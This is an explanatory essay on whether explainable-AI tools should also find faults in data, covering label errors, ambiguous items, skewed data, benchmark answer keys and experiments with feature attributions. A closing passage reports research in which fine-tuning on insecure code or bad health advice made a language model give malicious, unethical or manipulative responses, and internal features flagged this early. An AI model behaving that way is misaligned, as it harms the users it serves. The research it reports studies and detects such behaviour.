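# Should model explanation tools also diagnose the data?

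## Model explanations, data explanations and kinds of data fault

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for showing people how a trained model produces its outputs. Nearly all of these methods explain the model rather than the data. But a model can also do badly on a test because of faults in the examples it learned from or in the answers the test counts as correct. This raises the question of whether explanation tools should also help people find faults in the data.

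### Training data, test data and scores

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with answers. Suppose a developer wants a program that names the object in a photograph. The developer collects photographs and records an answer for each, such as "mouse" for a picture of a computer mouse. The recorded answer is the label, and the possible answers are the classes. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the learning step as an optimisation problem. Among all the functions h that it could produce, the learning algorithm looks for one that makes the average error over n examples as small as possible:

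(1/n) · Σ S(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its label, and S measures how far the model's output is from the label. The formula has no term for what the photograph actually shows, so training moves the model towards a wrong label just as it would towards a correct one.

The examples in that sum form the training set. A model could do well on them by memorising them, so developers hold back a test set of photographs that are not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's output matches the label. If 900 of 1,000 outputs match, accuracy is 90%. The other 100 items are only apparent failures, because a mismatch does not show whether the output or the label is wrong.

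Much of the evidence on faulty data comes from one collection of photographs, ImageNet-1k. It has 1,000 classes, more than a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*). The organisers never published the labels of the test images, so researchers usually test their models on the validation set.

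Tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots, work the same way. A benchmark is a published set of test items with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level arithmetic problems, and MMLU-Pro of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In both, a scoring program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, which serves as the labels. Other benchmarks present two responses to the same request, and the model has to pick the one recorded as better.

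Agents are language models that act through software, for instance by editing files and running commands. Their output is often code, so a benchmark may score them with software tests, small programs that check whether the changed code behaves as the task required. These tests also serve as a proxy for correctness, and a correct solution fails if one of them requires a function name that the task description never mentioned. The test set-up, which consists of the program that runs the agent and the grader that scores it, can also cause failures.

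### What a model explanation contains

A model explanation describes how or why a trained model produces its outputs. Burkart and Huber divide explanations into local ones, which concern a single prediction and hold only for that input and others close to it, and global ones, which concern the whole model. One way to get a global explanation is to train a small decision tree to imitate a complicated model and then read the tree.

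Most local explanations are feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For photographs, the simplest kind is the saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute how sensitive the score for a class, such as "mouse", is to a tiny change in each pixel. For colour images, they keep the largest sensitivity among each pixel's colour channels. The resulting map is the same size as the photograph and is brightest where small changes would affect the score most. Producing it takes little computation because it needs only a single backward pass through the network.

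LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), works by trial and error instead. It cuts the photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and outputs the few patches that matter most. For a medical model, LIME might list sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction "flu" and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss the reason for a prediction. For example, if a model classes every sepia-toned picture as "retro", no choice of patches will reveal that.

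SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the difference between a model's output for a given input and its average output among the features. In an invented example, a model's score for "mouse" averages 0.10 over all photographs and is 0.90 for one of them, and only two features matter, a mouse-shaped patch and a desk. Knowing only about the patch raises the expected score to 0.50, and knowing only about the desk raises it to 0.40. If the patch comes first, it adds 0.40 and the desk then adds 0.40. If the desk comes first, it adds 0.30 and the patch then adds 0.50. SHAP averages over the two orders and credits the patch with 0.45 and the desk with 0.35, which add up to the difference of 0.80. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so in practice SHAP programs approximate the average.

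A different family of methods examines the numbers a network computes between input and output. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) reviews several. Probing tests whether information such as a sentence's grammatical structure can be read from these numbers. Circuit analysis looks for groups of neurons that jointly carry out a task, such as working out who receives something in a sentence. Both are hard to scale to the largest models and generally need access to the model's weights.

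These methods do not use the item's recorded label. In Burkart and Huber's formal definition, a local explanation is a function of the model, an input and the model's prediction for that input. A LIME explanation of the output "desk" is therefore the same whether the test counts "desk" as right or wrong. Training data attribution involves the data more directly, since it estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, but it too starts from something the model did.

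### Explaining a dataset

In their position paper, Singh and colleagues define interpretation broadly, to include both relationships that a model has learned and relationships contained in data. They therefore distinguish explaining a language model, either a single output or the whole model, from using a language model to explain a dataset. They name dataset explanation as a research priority, along with explanations that a user can question in dialogue.

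In one of their examples, an analyst fits a simple model to a table of numbers, with one curve per column showing how the prediction changes with that column, and has a language model read the curves and describe anything surprising. In another, a program looks for a sentence that describes a pattern in a collection of texts, then tests it by giving it to a language model as an instruction and seeing whether the model's predictions improve. The same techniques can sometimes be used either to understand the model or to understand the data by way of the model.

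Singh and colleagues see data explanation as a means of discovery, through faster data analysis and new hypotheses for scientists to test. They do not discuss wrong labels. For diagnosing failures, data explanation means describing what a dataset contains, including its faults, in terms people can use. Finding faults is therefore one part of explaining data, and the priority Singh and colleagues give to data explanation supports it only indirectly. They also warn that language models often produce explanations with no basis in the data, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to find other people's mistakes.

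Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that most surveys of explainable AI concentrate on model predictions. They cite only four that address the data, including Burkart and Huber's. They propose that an explanation should cover six components, one of which is data.

### Wrong labels, ambiguous items and skewed data

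One photograph in ImageNet's validation set is labelled "computer mouse". When Volkov, Kisel and colleagues re-annotated the set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), they found the mouse in the photograph, but also a desk, a keyboard with its space bar, a mobile phone, a hooded sweatshirt, a T-shirt and a window shade, all of which are ImageNet classes. Small changes to this picture and its surroundings can illustrate each kind of fault.

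A label error is a recorded answer that competent reviewers would reject as wrong, such as the label "mouse" on a photograph of a desk and keyboard with no mouse. Statisticians speak of label noise, which *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) defines as discrepancies between the observed labels and an unobserved ground truth. Because the ground truth is unobserved, there is no record of the true answers to check the labels against, so any count of label errors depends on a second round of human judgement.

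In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) counts a label as wrong if its class is not among the objects that the re-annotators marked in the image. By Volkov and colleagues' annotations, this makes 11.1% of ImageNet's validation labels wrong. An analogous rule gives 15.7% with an older set of corrected labels, from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). The two sets agree on whether a label is right for 86% of the images. Such error rates therefore depend on who re-annotates the images and what instructions they follow.

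What counts as an error also depends on the task. In object detection, a model has to find and outline every object in a scene. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts overlooked objects and badly placed outlines as label errors, along with wrong class names. In language benchmarks, the errors are in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappear in later benchmarks built from them because the builders assumed the original answers were correct.

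With the mouse back in the picture, "mouse" and "desk" are both correct, so a model that outputs "desk" has made no obvious mistake. This is an ambiguous item, one for which more than one answer is defensible or whose wording leaves the answer open. Choosing the dominant object would not always help. Kisel and colleagues show another picture from the same class that has no clear main subject and contains visible objects from at least 11 other classes. Much of this ambiguity comes from how ImageNet was built. Its builders collected candidate images for each class from the web and asked paid workers only to confirm that the named object was present, without offering alternatives, so a label can be an arbitrary choice among several true ones.

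Ambiguity can also come from how the classes are defined. ImageNet has separate but overlapping classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers, so even a photograph of one computer and nothing else may have two correct labels.

The boundary between these two faults affects how many of each are counted. Guo counts an image with several labelled objects as correctly labelled if the original class is among them, which covers a further 30% of the validation images. Under a stricter view of what a single label should do, many of these would count as ambiguous. A wrong label needs replacing, whereas an ambiguous item needs to allow more than one answer. Volkov and colleagues accept any output that matches a class found in the image. Penquitt and colleagues instead ask at least 11 people to classify each object and record the share of votes for each class.

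Text data includes harder cases. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) counts a label as an error when an annotator gave it for an invalid reason, and treats disagreement for valid reasons as legitimate variation. In one item, four annotators read that newspaper preprints may cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and had to decide whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two wrote that the sentence leaves this open, one that it follows, and one that the sentence contradicts it. At least a month later, all four anonymously judged the written reasons, including their own. The annotators who chose "follows" and "contradicts" rejected their own reasons, so the dataset records both labels as errors. But two of the other three annotators accepted the reason for "contradicts", so a majority vote of peers would have kept that label as defensible.

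Data are skewed when some classes, groups or combinations of features are far more or less common than they are where the program will be used. Suppose every label is right and every photograph has one clear subject, but nearly all the mice lie on desks. No single photograph reveals the skew, and it may not be a fault if the program will be used only on photographs of office desks.

*Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes several kinds of data fault. Computer mice may be rare compared with other classes, or photographs taken on sofas may be rare whatever they show. Some settings may be missing from the training data altogether. Desks and mice may also appear together in training but not in use. This is a misleading correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the dataset but not in the task itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a similar example. If nearly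 every keyboard in the training pictures stands next to a monitor, a model may learn to detect monitors instead. Its score for "keyboard" then drops when the monitor is removed from the picture, but stays fairly high when the keyboard is removed.

The consequences depend on whether the fault sits in the test set or in the training set.

| Fault | Mouse example | In the test set | In the training set |
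|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | Label "mouse", no mouse in the picture | A correct output counts as a failure, and the output "mouse" earns a point | The model may learn to output "mouse" for pictures without one |
| Ambiguous item | Mouse, desk and keyboard in view, label "mouse" | A defensible output such as "desk" counts as a failure | The model may learn which true answer the dataset happens to favour |
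| Skewed data | Correct labels, nearly every mouse on a desk | Few items check mice elsewhere, so real failures stay hidden | The model may rely on the desk and miss a mouse on a sofa |

A fault in test data can make a model appear to fail when it hasn't, and correcting the fault changes the score but not the model. A fault in training data can cause a real failure, which persists until someone repairs the model. The same item may even be acceptable in one kind of data and harmful in the other. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* makes this point about pairs of nearly equivalent responses. In training, noise in the verdicts averages out over many examples, but in a benchmark each verdict is treated as the truth.

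Real datasets mix these faults. Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class in ImageNet's training set consists mainly of canoes but includes many kayaks and other boats. In the validation set, every image in that class shows a kayak. A model that could tell the two boats apart and labelled only canoes as "canoe" would score zero on the class.

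## The argument for explaining the data, premise by premise

A developer who saw a score of zero on ImageNet's "canoe" class would probably start by looking for a fault in the model. Feature attributions might well highlight the boat in each photograph, which is where a good model should be looking. A developer who knew little about boats would not learn from them that the boats were kayaks. The argument for explaining data as well as models starts from cases like this. It has five premises:

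1. An apparent failure can come from the model, the data or the test set-up.
2. A model explanation that takes the recorded data as given does not show which of these is the cause.
3. Data faults are common enough to matter.
4. People or programs can find the faults with a tolerable rate of error.
5. People make better decisions when they see the faults together with the model explanation.

The conclusion is that tools for explaining models should also show people the faults in the data. "Should" can mean anything from "it would help" to "no explanation deserves trust without it", and the stronger readings require stronger premises.

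### What the premises claim

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a riddle that shows how an answer can be marked wrong for different reasons. Someone adds two eggs to a carton of six, then eats one and replaces another that has spoiled. The riddle asks how many eggs "have left the basket", although it has not mentioned a basket. The answer is 2 if "left" means departed, but 7 if the writer meant to ask how many eggs are left.

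Suppose a benchmark used this riddle with 7 in its answer key. A model that answered 6 would have miscounted, while one that answered 2 would have given a defensible answer to an ambiguous question. A third that answered "seven" might fail only because the grader was searching for a digit. The benchmark would mark all three simply as wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that flaws in task set-up or reward design can make benchmarks substantially under- or overestimate a model's performance.

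Feature attributions do not use the recorded answer, so they cannot separate these causes on their own. A person reading an attribution for the answer 2 might still notice the problem. For example, if it highlighted "left" and "basket", the reader might go back and find no basket. The premise is about what the explanation contains. Experiments would be needed to measure how often people work out the rest themselves.

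Whether data faults are common enough to matter depends on how good the model is. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels are wrong, and a model gives the true answer to 90% of the items, whether or not their labels are right. It really fails on 100 items. It also gives the true answer to 27 of the 30 wrongly labelled items, and the benchmark counts those as failures too. If none of its mistakes happens to match a wrong label, it has 127 apparent failures, and 21% of them are merely apparent. A model that gives the true answer to 99% of the items has only 10 real failures but about 30 merely apparent ones, which make up three-quarters of the total. In general, with a label error rate e and a true accuracy a, the merely apparent share is

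ea / (ea + 1 − a)

The same 30 labels are a minor problem when testing the weaker model but account for most of the stronger model's apparent failures. ImageNet's error rate is well above 3% by either count given earlier.

Faults in data are hard to find. Geerts and Bertossi (2020), in *Data Quality and Explainable AI*, treat dirtiness as relative to the machine-learning task, so a program cannot find all the faults by looking at the data alone. Paterakis and colleagues report that current methods struggle with broad questions such as "Is my data reliable?" They offer techniques for narrower questions, such as whether the missing values follow a pattern. Good answers to those may not show whether the labels are right. How many mistaken flags are tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged items. If half the flags are mistaken, a reviewer who checks every flagged item loses some time,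 but a program that deletes them all throws away good data.

Of the five claims, only the one about better decisions concerns people's behaviour. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, tested explanations of training data in four scenarios. They concluded that such explanations could affect how far users trust a system and could help them assess its fairness. But a change in users' judgement is not necessarily an improvement. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, proposed warning labels that state an explanation's limits.

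### Merely apparent failures and failures caused by data

The first premise lists the model and the data as separate causes, but a fault in the model often comes from the data it learned from. It therefore matters whether a data fault is in the training data or the test. In the egg riddle, the fault is in the test, so adding 2 to the answer key removes the failure without any change to the model.

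Tulu-3, an open language model, is an example of how faulty training data can affect a model. Its developers trained it on requests paired with model-generated responses. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 of these pairs for features of the requests that tended to occur with seemingly unrelated features of the responses. They found, among other links, that responses to mathematics problems often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the examples.

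Jiang and colleagues then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had picked up the habit. The phrase appeared most readily when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and such problems triggered it even when they were about coding. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model with different training, never produced it. Correcting an answer key would not remove the phrase from Tulu-3's responses. Its developers would have to change the examples and retrain the model, or train the habit out some other way.

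This habit is fairly harmless. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, give an example with higher stakes, in which developers build a model of lung cancer risk from American data and someone uses it for a resident of Delhi. The air in the two places differs, so the estimate may be wrong even if every American record is accurate. If the test data also came from Americans, the error would not show up in the model's test score.

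But a fault in training data does not prove that the model failed because of it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a well-known case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Popular datasets for this task contained misleading correlations that let models predict the label from only one of the two sentences. Yet Srikanth and Rudinger found in 2022 that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on these shortcuts. To find out whether a model uses a shortcut, someone has to test the model as well as the data.

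The remedy also does not always have to lie in the data. Some researchers filtered out the examples with shortcuts or collected harder ones, while others changed the training method so that their models avoided the shortcuts even when trained on the biased datasets. Tracing a failure to the training data therefore identifies a cause, and repairing the data is the most direct remedy, but a developer may have easier options.

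### How strong a conclusion the premises support

The weakest conclusion is that checking the data usefully supplements explaining the model. A stronger one is that explanation tools should include such checks as standard. The strongest is that no explanation should be trusted without them. The table lists what each conclusion requires.

| Premise | Useful supplement | Standard part of the tool | Condition for trusting any explanation |
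|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent failures have several possible causes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model explanations do not show which cause is at work | True of some explanations | True of the explanations the tool produces | True of every explanation |
| Data faults are common enough to matter | In some datasets | In most datasets on which people use the tool | In nearly all datasets |
| People or programs can find the faults with tolerable error | By any means, including slow manual checks | Cheaply enough for routine use | Reliably enough to clear a dataset as sound |
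| People decide better when they see both together | Not required | Yes | Not required |

Data explanations can supplement model explanations without being shown alongside them, because a developer who audits the labels in a spreadsheet also benefits. Much of the published support is for a claim of about this strength. Geerts and Bertossi argue that explainable AI helps people understand the data behind a model as well as the model. They suggest using explanations to define and measure dirty data and to propose repairs, but give few technical details. Jiang and colleagues call the importance of interpreting models through their data "neglected". By examining data, they found behaviour they could then confirm in a model, as with Tulu-3. This supports using data analysis but leaves open whether it belongs in the same tool as a saliency map.

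Making data checks standard in explanation tools requires evidence that people do better when they see explanations of both the data and the model. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) takes the view that they do, citing earlier studies in which combining the two gave more comprehensive and effective insights. Saeed and Omlin want a practical, measurable way to tell users about data quality. They propose that researchers first choose which dimensions of quality matter, then define and measure them, and work out how to communicate the results and the risks.

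Saeed and Omlin reviewed 58 papers on explainable AI and list two that raise the communication of data quality, compared with 23 that call for more formal definitions and measures. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2020) likewise says that explainability in data collection and preparation has received too little attention compared with work on algorithms. These observations show that explaining the data was neglected at the time, but they don't show that every tool should do it.

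Treating data as a normal part of an explanation has some official backing. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. The guidance lists six main types of explanation, including a "data explanation", which covers what data went into a particular decision and how. An organisation could give such an explanation without checking any labels, so the guidance gives clearer support for explaining data than for diagnosing its faults. It is also good practice rather than a statutory code.

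An idea similar to the condition for trust appeared early in medicine. Cabitza, Campagner and Ciucci (2019), in *New Frontiers in Explainable AI*, distinguish the "gold standard", the answers that a system treats as true, from the individual annotations behind it. They propose several measures of the quality of these data, including how true and how representative they are, to help people interpret the AI's advice. A doctor might reasonably give less weight to a system's advice if its gold standard was based on poor annotations. But distrusting the advice is different from distrusting an explanation of how the system arrived at it, and the ambitious conclusion conflates the two.

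### Objections and replies

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and bad training data do not make it unfaithful. If a model learned to detect keyboards by looking for monitors, a map that highlights the monitor is faithful and useful. Burkart and Huber accept this when they write that, with low-quality data, an explanation "could be correct but based on inconsistent data".

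This objection refutes the claim that no explanation deserves trust until someone has checked the data, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that anyone who wants to explain a model's failure has to check that it is one. If the label is at fault, a faithful account of the model's reasoning is still true, but it can't answer "Why did the model get this wrong?" because the model made no mistake. The objection also doesn't weaken the case for a supplement, since a developer who knows that the model looks at monitors still has to decide whether to change the photographs or the training method.

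Skewed data can also make it hard to say what a faithful explanation would be. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the model to output the masculine article "el". The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might respond to males, in which case its role does not imply bias. Both interpretations fit every training example, so the researcher needs to know which cases the data lack, such as female doctors, and test the neuron on sentences about them before deciding what it means.

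A different objection is that data diagnosis lies outside the field. Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as analysis that examines a model's internals and makes causal claims by intervening on them, for instance by switching off a component. Training data attribution does neither, because it traces behaviour to the data without examining the computation in between. Barez and colleagues also exclude filtering and rebalancing of training data, which they class as safety interventions rather than tools for understanding an existing model.

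But the same definition leaves out LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, which are among the best-known explanation tools. It was meant to define one branch of interpretability, not to decide what a tool for diagnosing failures should contain. Barez and colleagues devote a chapter to training data attribution because researchers increasingly combine the two approaches. These researchers use mechanistic analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then check it with data attribution or a search of the training text. This answers the objection better for attribution than for label checking. Finding the examples that shaped a behaviour does not establish whether their labels are right, so checking labels remains a separate task.

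Under the heading "Analyzing models, not data", Saeed and Omlin report a proposal that seems to count against explaining the data. According to the proposal, statisticians often rely on false assumptions about data, such as that values follow a bell curve, and would learn more by fitting a flexible model and analysing that. This advice is about how to draw knowledge from data, and it may well be sound when the data are good. But a flexible model fitted to wrong labels will tend to reproduce them, so following the advice makes it more important to check the labels first.

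Lee and colleagues raise a more interesting possibility, that interpreting a model could be a way of evaluating it. Two models with the same score may work differently, one by sound reasoning and the other by a brittle shortcut. If researchers could tell which was which by inspecting the mechanism, they would depend less on test labels, and faults in those labels would matter less.

Lee and colleagues require claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of the four common families of methods they compare meets all three standards. Even a method that did would need some account of what the model should do. For example, inspection might show that a model separates canoes from kayaks by the shape of the deck. Whether that is a good mechanism depends on whether "canoe" is supposed to include kayaks, which the people who define the task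 must decide.

Interpreting the model may also help with the data. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break a model's internal activity into features people can often name. Lee and colleagues note that these networks may help uncover mislabelled examples, but often fail on data unlike the data used to build them.

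## What feature attributions reveal about faulty data

Feature attributions do not use an item's recorded label, but a wrong label in the training data might change the model enough to show up in its attributions. A developer could then find the wrong label with an ordinary explanation tool. Several groups of researchers have tested this idea by planting faults in training data.

A wrong training label can affect an attribution only through the model's weights, which also depend on thousands of other examples. A fault shared by many examples should therefore be easier to see than a single wrong label. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested attributions on both kinds of fault.

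### Misleading backgrounds and flipped labels

Adebayo and colleagues collected about 10,000 photographs, half of birds and half of dogs, and trained a small network to tell them apart. It was right on 94% of test images. They then planted a misleading correlation by placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures scored 97% on images of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had learned to rely on the backgrounds.

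To find out whether attributions would reveal this, they produced maps with 15 methods, including saliency maps, LIME and SHAP. They compared each map with a mask of where it ought to be bright, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). This index compares two pictures patch by patch. For matching patches x and y, the score is

(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance (a measure of contrast), and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two patches are bright and dark in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the denominator away from zero. The whole picture's score is the average over its patches, and identical pictures score 1. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high in *Post hoc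 Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Two random images usually score far below 0.1. Patches that are almost black in both pictures also score close to 1, which raises the scores of maps with few bright pixels.

The researchers used two masks for the bird and dog pictures. The strict mask put all the weight on the background. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The looser mask also took into account the map that the model produced for the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it, but this comparison is lenient because part of the expected answer comes from an attribution. Most methods still did at least moderately well against both masks, so the maps revealed the misleading background.

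The result for wrong labels was different. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network with 10% of the training labels flipped, and its test accuracy was 88%. They then compared maps of the same training image from two models, one trained with the right label for that image and one with the wrong label. The SSIM between the maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. The map for a dog labelled "bird" would look much the same as the map for that dog labelled "dog".

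Maps that look alike can still differ in their numbers. In another experiment, the researchers made saliency maps for small pictures of clothing with two networks, one trained on clothing and one on handwritten digits. The structural similarity (SSIM) of the maps was 0.70, but their rankings of the pixels by importance were almost uncorrelated. A program might therefore detect a trace of a wrong label that a person would miss. But this comparison would require a second model trained with the right label, and anyone who knew the right label would not need the map to find the error.

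Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs with the model's outputs and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the type of map, and 2 or 3 for a model trained with each breed on its own background. Most participants said the maps had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

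Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, but overwhelmingly because of its outputs rather than the maps. This was an easy case because the researchers had randomised all of the training labels, which made the model's mistakes obvious. A model trained on only a few wrong labels would give mostly correct outputs, and the study did not test whether people would notice the problem. Participants who knew what a pug looks like could also judge the outputs themselves. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently on tasks they know nothing about.

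### Faults that nobody suspects

The background test was favourable to attributions because the misleading feature was present in the pictures and the researchers knew what it was. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) tested a case where the feature was missing from the picture being explained. They added a red square to the corner of training pictures of sheep, left the cows alone, and tested the model on pictures without squares. It often mistook sheep for cows. When they applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that most influenced the score for a class, to one of these mistakes, it highlighted mainly the sheep. The model had made the mistake because the square was missing, and a map cannot highlight something that is not in the picture. Bacha and George found the cause by tracing the output to influential training images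 and making attribution maps for those images.

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people could find a misleading feature without knowing about it in advance. They planted hospital tags, stripes or a background blur in X-rays and dog photographs. In images that contained the planted feature, attributions picked out the tags and stripes but were unreliable for the blur.

The attributions also highlighted tags that the models did not use. On hand X-rays with a tag, maps from models that relied on the tag had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.65 to 0.81 with a mask showing only the tag. Maps from models that did not rely on it still scored 0.46 to 0.61. For the dog photographs, the two ranges overlapped almost completely. A bright tag on the map was therefore weak evidence that the model relied on it.

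The study included 200 participants, some of whom were warned about possible misleading features. Those who weren't warned gave a defective model a median rating of 4 out of 5 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation tested. The explanations may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Even among those who were warned, only the group using a method called TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept the user supplies, such as a hospital tag, so the user has to suspect the tag first.

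*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods and concludes that some may be effective at detecting unknown misleading correlations.

### Choosing between a sound model and a mislabelled one

A single flipped label is hard to detect, but attributions might help when a whole class is wrong. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, trained two networks to detect buses and trains. One learned from correctly labelled photographs. In the other's training data, every image labelled "bus or train" showed a car, van or truck, so that network in effect became a car detector.

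The participants, who all had some experience of machine learning, first studied 32 example images with both models' outputs. They then answered 15 questions, most of which asked which model was more likely to be right about a new image. One group saw no maps. Others saw them with the examples only, or with both the examples and the questions. The maps came from Grad-CAM, from SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of an image, or from an "oracle". The researchers drew the oracle maps by simple rules, not with a real explanation method, so that the difference between the two models' maps always indicated the right answer.

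| Maps shown | Accuracy, maps with examples only | Accuracy, maps with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

No kind of map led to a significant improvement. Im and colleagues made six comparisons with the group that saw no maps, so they required a p-value below 0.0083. The result closest to that threshold was SmoothGrad's fall to 48.9%, at 0.010. But the study had only 42 usable participants in seven groups, about six per group, and the margins of error were around nine or ten percentage points. A useful gain could easily have gone undetected, and the rise to 80.0% may be one. The oracle result is still discouraging, since one would expect maps that give away the answer to have a large effect. Participants interpreted these maps in very different ways.

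The one benefit was in how people described the models. Five of the 12 people who saw oracle maps mentioned that one model mistook cars or other vehicles for buses and trains, compared with one of the six who saw no maps and three of the 24 who saw real maps. The benefit therefore came from oracle maps, which no developer has.

In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change the output of a model that was not faulty. The maps again made no significant difference to accuracy, and this time participants who saw them gave worse descriptions. Five of the six people without maps noticed that the model's output did not change after it had found no bus or train, compared with three of the 24 who saw real maps.

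These experiments used the image classifiers and attribution methods of their time. Most of the networks were fairly small by today's standards, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of data or explanation.

### Faults in tables and in the model's error

Attributions have done better on tables, where each column has its own meaning. In a test reported in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), participants looked for a fault caused by missing values. They did better with SHAP, or with a model shown as one curve per column, than with LIME or the model's predictions alone. Those with SHAP were correct about 67% of the time.

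Feature attributions can also take the recorded answer into account. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) applies SHAP to a model's error on each item instead of its output, and assigns each feature a share of that error. The researchers tested this on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, training it on one year of records and running it on the next three. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share of the error assigned to room 6 changed clearly when the swap began.

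The same method also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. The share assigned to general anaesthesia rose sharply, and the researchers traced the rise to a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) likewise found that explaining the error of a model that predicts deaths gave different insights from explaining its output.

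The faults in the hospital data were in the inputs, though, not in the recorded durations. A large error on a single item could mean that either the model or the recorded answer is wrong, and dividing the error among the features does not show which. The method worked here because the faults affected many records over a period of time.

### Newer explanations of language models

For language models, recent evidence comes mainly from experiments and cases in which much of the training data was faulty. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, some of which contained insecure code or wrong health advice. Enough bad examples make a model give malicious or unethical responses to unrelated questions. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after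 fine-tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although their tests of the model's behaviour found no malicious responses at that level. These responses appeared only when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

An internal feature therefore signalled bad data earlier than the model's behaviour did. But Wang and colleagues found the feature by studying models already known to misbehave, and they describe this as a relatively straightforward case. The feature also does not identify which examples are bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar changes in four models trained on three harmful datasets. Features for sarcasm and manipulation became stronger, while those for refusal became weaker.

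Another case comes from Anthropic, where Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed a way to describe a model's internal activity in English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy of the model writes a description, another tries to reconstruct the activity from it, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts how these descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. This led the Anthropic researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

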